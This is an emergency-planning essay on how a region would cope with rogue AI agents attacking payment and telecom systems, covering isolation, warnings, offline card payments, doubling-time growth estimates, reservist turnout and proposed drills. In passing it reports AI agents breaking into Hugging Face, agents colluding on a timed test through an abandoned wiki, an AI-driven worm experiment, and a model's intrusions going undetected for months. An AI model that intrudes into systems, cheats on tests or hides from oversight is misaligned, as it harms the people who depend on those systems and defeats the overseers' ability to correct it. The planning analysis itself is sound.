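**Diagnosis** would probably begin with a wrong guess. Hugging Face called the FBI, according to PBS, after a break-in in July 2026 that turned out to be the work of AI agents, not a human hacker. Volunteers could quickly help with diagnosis. In September, researchers reported that thousands of AI agents had used an abandoned German wiki to trade answers on a timed test. Within hours, independent researcher Jonas Wiedermann-Möller was sharing other sites, which his own AI agent had found by searching for odd names and phrases that those agents reused.

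He belongs to a volunteer group that traced likely AI agent activity to at least 14 websites, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). Much of what the group found lacks independent confirmation, and for most of the new sites the volunteers could not tell who was running the agents. That information would be in companies' private logs, which volunteers cannot open but a liaison can ask for.

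**Isolation** is very disruptive. When Kyivstar and Ukraine's security services detected the attack, they deliberately turned off the whole network, which contained the hackers but also cut off the customers. An operator in the scenario might hesitate for hours over the same decision. A legal order would make the decision easier and move some of the blame from the company to the state.

Ukraine's fallback for such a failure was to let subscribers use rival networks. This failed because Kyivstar's own network had to send the other operators information about its subscribers, as the country's digital ministry explained in Bukvy's *Large-scale failure of Kyivstar mobile operator*. A drill that actually switched off one operator would probably have exposed the flaw.

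**Warnings** held up better. By about 4 p.m. on the first day, the governor of the Kyiv region had announced that police and emergency workers would use loudspeakers where sirens were out. Another 75 settlements had a second warning system, and the city of Dnipro told residents to listen to local radio and watch Telegram channels, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Hack on phone operator causes issues with air raid alert*. Ukrinform's *Air raid alert system disabled after cyberattack on Kyivstar telecom operator* mentions that the region had also set up public help points with Wi-Fi before the attack. Officials in Kharkiv, who did not blame the hack for their siren problems, recommended a phone app, which would have been no use to anyone without a connection.

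**False messages** would be hard to correct because a true account would also sound like a rumour. In November 2026 a Microsoft outage, a halt to all US flights and trouble at several large banks came within days of each other, and many people suspected AI. Tangermann (2026) reported in *Wait, Why Did Every Major Bank Just Go Down?* that Chase blamed a technical fault and that Microsoft said its AI had played no part. In the scenario, residents who had heard such denials might not believe a company whether it confirmed or denied an AI attack. A liaison at the bank regulator could at least give the mayor and the radio station the same facts.

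### Food and medicine without card payments

Keeping food and medicine moving depends most on work done years earlier. Shops would still have stock and most customers would have money in the bank, but they couldn't complete a sale. In a survey of 25 central banks, more than 70 percent thought losing their country's biggest payment company for a day would pose a significant or critical threat to the financial system. Yet 92 percent reported that their country had no offline payments, or only limited or proprietary kinds (Tronco 2026, *Central banks call a 24-hour payments outage a 'critical or significant' threat*).

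In smaller payment failures, people have fallen back on cash. A ransomware attack on the American processor BridgePay in February led some merchants and local governments to accept only cash. In June a power failure at the processor Worldpay sent customers of British pubs and shops to cash machines during an England football match (Ingham, 2026, *Worldpay outage leaves pubs and shops scrambling for cash during England match*). In the scenario many cash machines might be out of service too, as some were in Ukraine.

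A few countries have prepared a better option, offline card payment. Once the customer enters a PIN, the card's chip and the shop's terminal approve the purchase without a network connection. The terminal stores the transaction and sends it when the connection returns. Danish planners want every adult with a Danish bank card to be able to buy groceries and medicine this way for at least a week, and 82 percent of adults already hold a physical card that works offline, according to Danmarks Nationalbank's *Recommendations for citizens*. Switzerland's Federal Office for National Economic Supply developed a nationwide scheme with the central bank, banks, payment companies and retailers.

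The Swiss scheme is partly a formal plan and partly a product of standing ties, since no member of that group could have built it alone. In the scenario, somebody would have to bear the loss if a customer's account was empty, and the scheme might fail if the agents had reached the terminals' software.

If power, phones and internet all fail, customers can pay only with cash or by delayed card payment at battery-powered terminals, according to the Dutch Payments Association's *Prepare for major payment failure with good fallback options*. The association advises keeping €70 at home for each adult and €30 for each child. In a region of one million people, a fifth of them children, that would come to €62 million. No emergency manager could hand out that much cash on a Monday afternoon, but households could already have it at home.

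### Growth before a team assembles

Suppose the agents are in 10 systems at 8 a.m. on Monday and the number doubles every six hours. A team on two days' notice would face 2,560 affected systems, because the number would have doubled eight times. A team that assembled in four hours would face about 16, because the number would have grown by a factor of 2^(4/6), or about 1.6.

If the faster team then waited eight hours after assembling for lawyers to approve its access, the number of affected systems would have quadrupled to 40 by the time it started work. Every hour of delay adds about 12 percent to that number, whether the cause is travel, a missing phone number or a contract.

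The result depends heavily on the doubling time, as the growth factors show.

| Doubling time | After 4 hours | After 12 hours | After 48 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 2 | 8 | 4,096 |
| 6 hours | 1.6 | 4 | 256 |
| 24 hours | 1.1 | 1.4 | 4 |
| 72 hours | 1.04 | 1.1 | 1.6 |

If the number doubled only every three days, the team on two days' notice would be about as well placed as the four-hour team is when it doubles every six hours. WannaCry infected hundreds of thousands of computers within days. If it went from one to 200,000 in three days, it doubled about every four hours on average. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which an AI-driven program took about five days to reach half of the 33 machines on an isolated network, spreading at a roughly steady rate at first. Six hours is therefore a pessimistic but not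 absurd assumption for AI agents today.

Exponential growth also stops when the agents run out of systems they can reach. If the region had 5,000 vulnerable systems, the agents would be in all of them by about hour 54. In that case, the reserve team would arrive in time to help with repairs. After the CrowdStrike outage, repairs took days and needed many people.

The least realistic assumption may be that the crisis begins on Monday morning. Anthropic took months to find one of the intrusions by its own model. If the agents had been in the payment company's systems since the summer, the difference between four hours and two days would matter much less than whether anyone had been checking the logs.

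### How many reservists would come

At the 90 percent availability that ALERT wanted, 36 of the 40 reservists could serve, but at 50 percent only 20 could. If the team worked around the clock in three shifts, it would have 12 people on duty in the first case and fewer than seven in the second, which is less than one for each of the seven tasks. At 50 percent, the nine-member team that Sentinel had recruited would shrink to four or five.

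The average can also hide the loss of the people who matter most. Suppose 10 of the 40 are security engineers, and their employers keep eight of them at work because of the attack. If 27 of the other 30 come, the turnout is a respectable 29, but only two of them can read a server log.

The fifty percent figure is an illustration, since no such team has ever been called up in a large cyberattack. It would matter less if the team's job were to collect reports and draft advice, which most members could do, and more if the region expected the team to diagnose the attack.

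### Which shortage matters most

Supporters of the four arrangements disagree partly because they expect different shortages. Those who want formal plans worry about a shortage of authority, and those who want reserve teams worry about a shortage of expertise. Dynes and others who trust improvisation think there are plenty of people to help if officials let them. Supporters of liaisons think responders lose most time because they do not know each other. Kulveit and Leech proposed a reserve team, but *Case for emergency response teams* also contains some evidence that supports the liaison view. They wrote that their Covid group had been effective only because its core members already knew each other.

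In the scenario, each view is right about some tasks. Isolating systems depends on authority, diagnosis depends on expertise and access to logs, and visiting isolated people depends on having enough people to do it. Coordinating banks and shops on Monday afternoon is much easier for people who have already met.

Offline payments have already produced a dispute over authority. Finance Finland, the Finnish financial industry's association, argues in *On card-based payments during prolonged disruptions* (2026) that voluntary preparation works better than legislation, which reaches only some of the companies involved. The association has an interest in avoiding new rules, but the Riksbank's *Payments Report 2026* (2026) gives its argument some support. Sweden's central bank agreed with a large group of companies that people should be able to buy essentials by card offline by 1 July 2026, and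 many companies outside the Riksbank's rules chose to take part. However, 71 percent of the central banks in the survey that Tronco reported named offline payments among the issues most in need of public intervention.

A timed drill could show which shortage matters most. Observers would record whether each task stalled because nobody had permission, understood the problem, was free to do the work, or knew whom to ask. The organisers would then repeat the drill with the longest delay removed, for example by issuing signed disconnection orders in advance. If those orders barely reduced the total time, authority was not the main shortage.

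Existing drills include too few of the organisations needed for this. In 2026 the G7 simulated a cyberattack on all its members at once, but the US Treasury (2026) lists only finance ministries, central banks, bank supervisors and market authorities as participants. The G7 is also planning exercises on AI risks but had announced no date by mid-October, according to EconoTimes' *G7 Plans Tabletop Exercises on Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2026). Those exercises could produce the record if organisers invited a phone company, a supermarket chain, a hospital and a volunteer group.

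### Whether readiness lasts

Sceptics of reserve teams doubt that anyone can keep one ready for years without an emergency, and the history of ALERT supports their doubt. In his appeal on Manifund, Sempere wrote that several people had taken up the idea and each had given up as other parts of life got in the way. Supporters can point to Red Cross chapters, although these have regular small disasters to work on.

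Formal plans and liaisons can decay too, but the decay is harder to notice because the document or job title remains. Many shops don't prepare even when their own sales are at stake. Four in ten Dutch retail locations have taken no measures against a card payment failure, according to the Dutch Payments Association.

The best record of availability would be a series of unannounced call-ups, with the results published each year. A single call to 40 reservists would be enough to distinguish 90 percent availability from 50 percent. At 90 percent, a turnout of 28 or fewer would be extremely unlikely, and at 50 percent, a turnout above 28 would happen less than one time in a hundred. One call a year for five years would show whether availability was falling.

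A call on an ordinary day would still overstate how many of the team are available, because employers would not need their engineers then. The organisers should therefore call during a real outage, such as the bank failures of November 2026, and ask who could start work within two days. Sempere also suggested an exercise on an event the reservists had never considered, which would test whether they could handle a crisis they had not rehearsed.

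Inspectors could test the other arrangements just as simply. They could ring every number on a liaison list at 3 a.m. and count the answers, or disconnect the terminals in a sample of shops for an hour and count the completed sales.

### Whether preparation crowds out improvisation

The last disagreement is over whether planning pushes volunteers aside, as Dynes feared, or makes people better at improvising, as Kreps thought.

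Ukraine's experience partly supports Kreps's view. The planned fallback to other phone networks failed, but people improvised with loudspeakers, local radio and a second set of sirens that already existed. However, the improvisers were mostly officials, and the reports on Kyivstar contain little about whether residents organised their own warnings or whether anybody stopped them.

Researchers could test this directly by randomly choosing ten of 20 similar towns to get a written plan and training for officials, while the other ten got nothing until later. All 20 would then face the same unannounced drill, with phones and cards out of use for a day. Observers would count the useful tasks that people without an assigned role completed, and how many offers of help officials accepted, ignored or refused. If residents did less in the towns with plans, and officials did not make up the difference,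 Dynes would be right about that kind of plan.

The drill should also make part of the plan unusable halfway through, for example by announcing that the backup radio channel is dead. The time officials take to abandon the written procedure would show whether training had made them more or less flexible. With ten towns on each side, the study could detect only a large effect. A third group of towns, whose plan told officials how to receive volunteers, would show whether the content of a plan matters more than having one.
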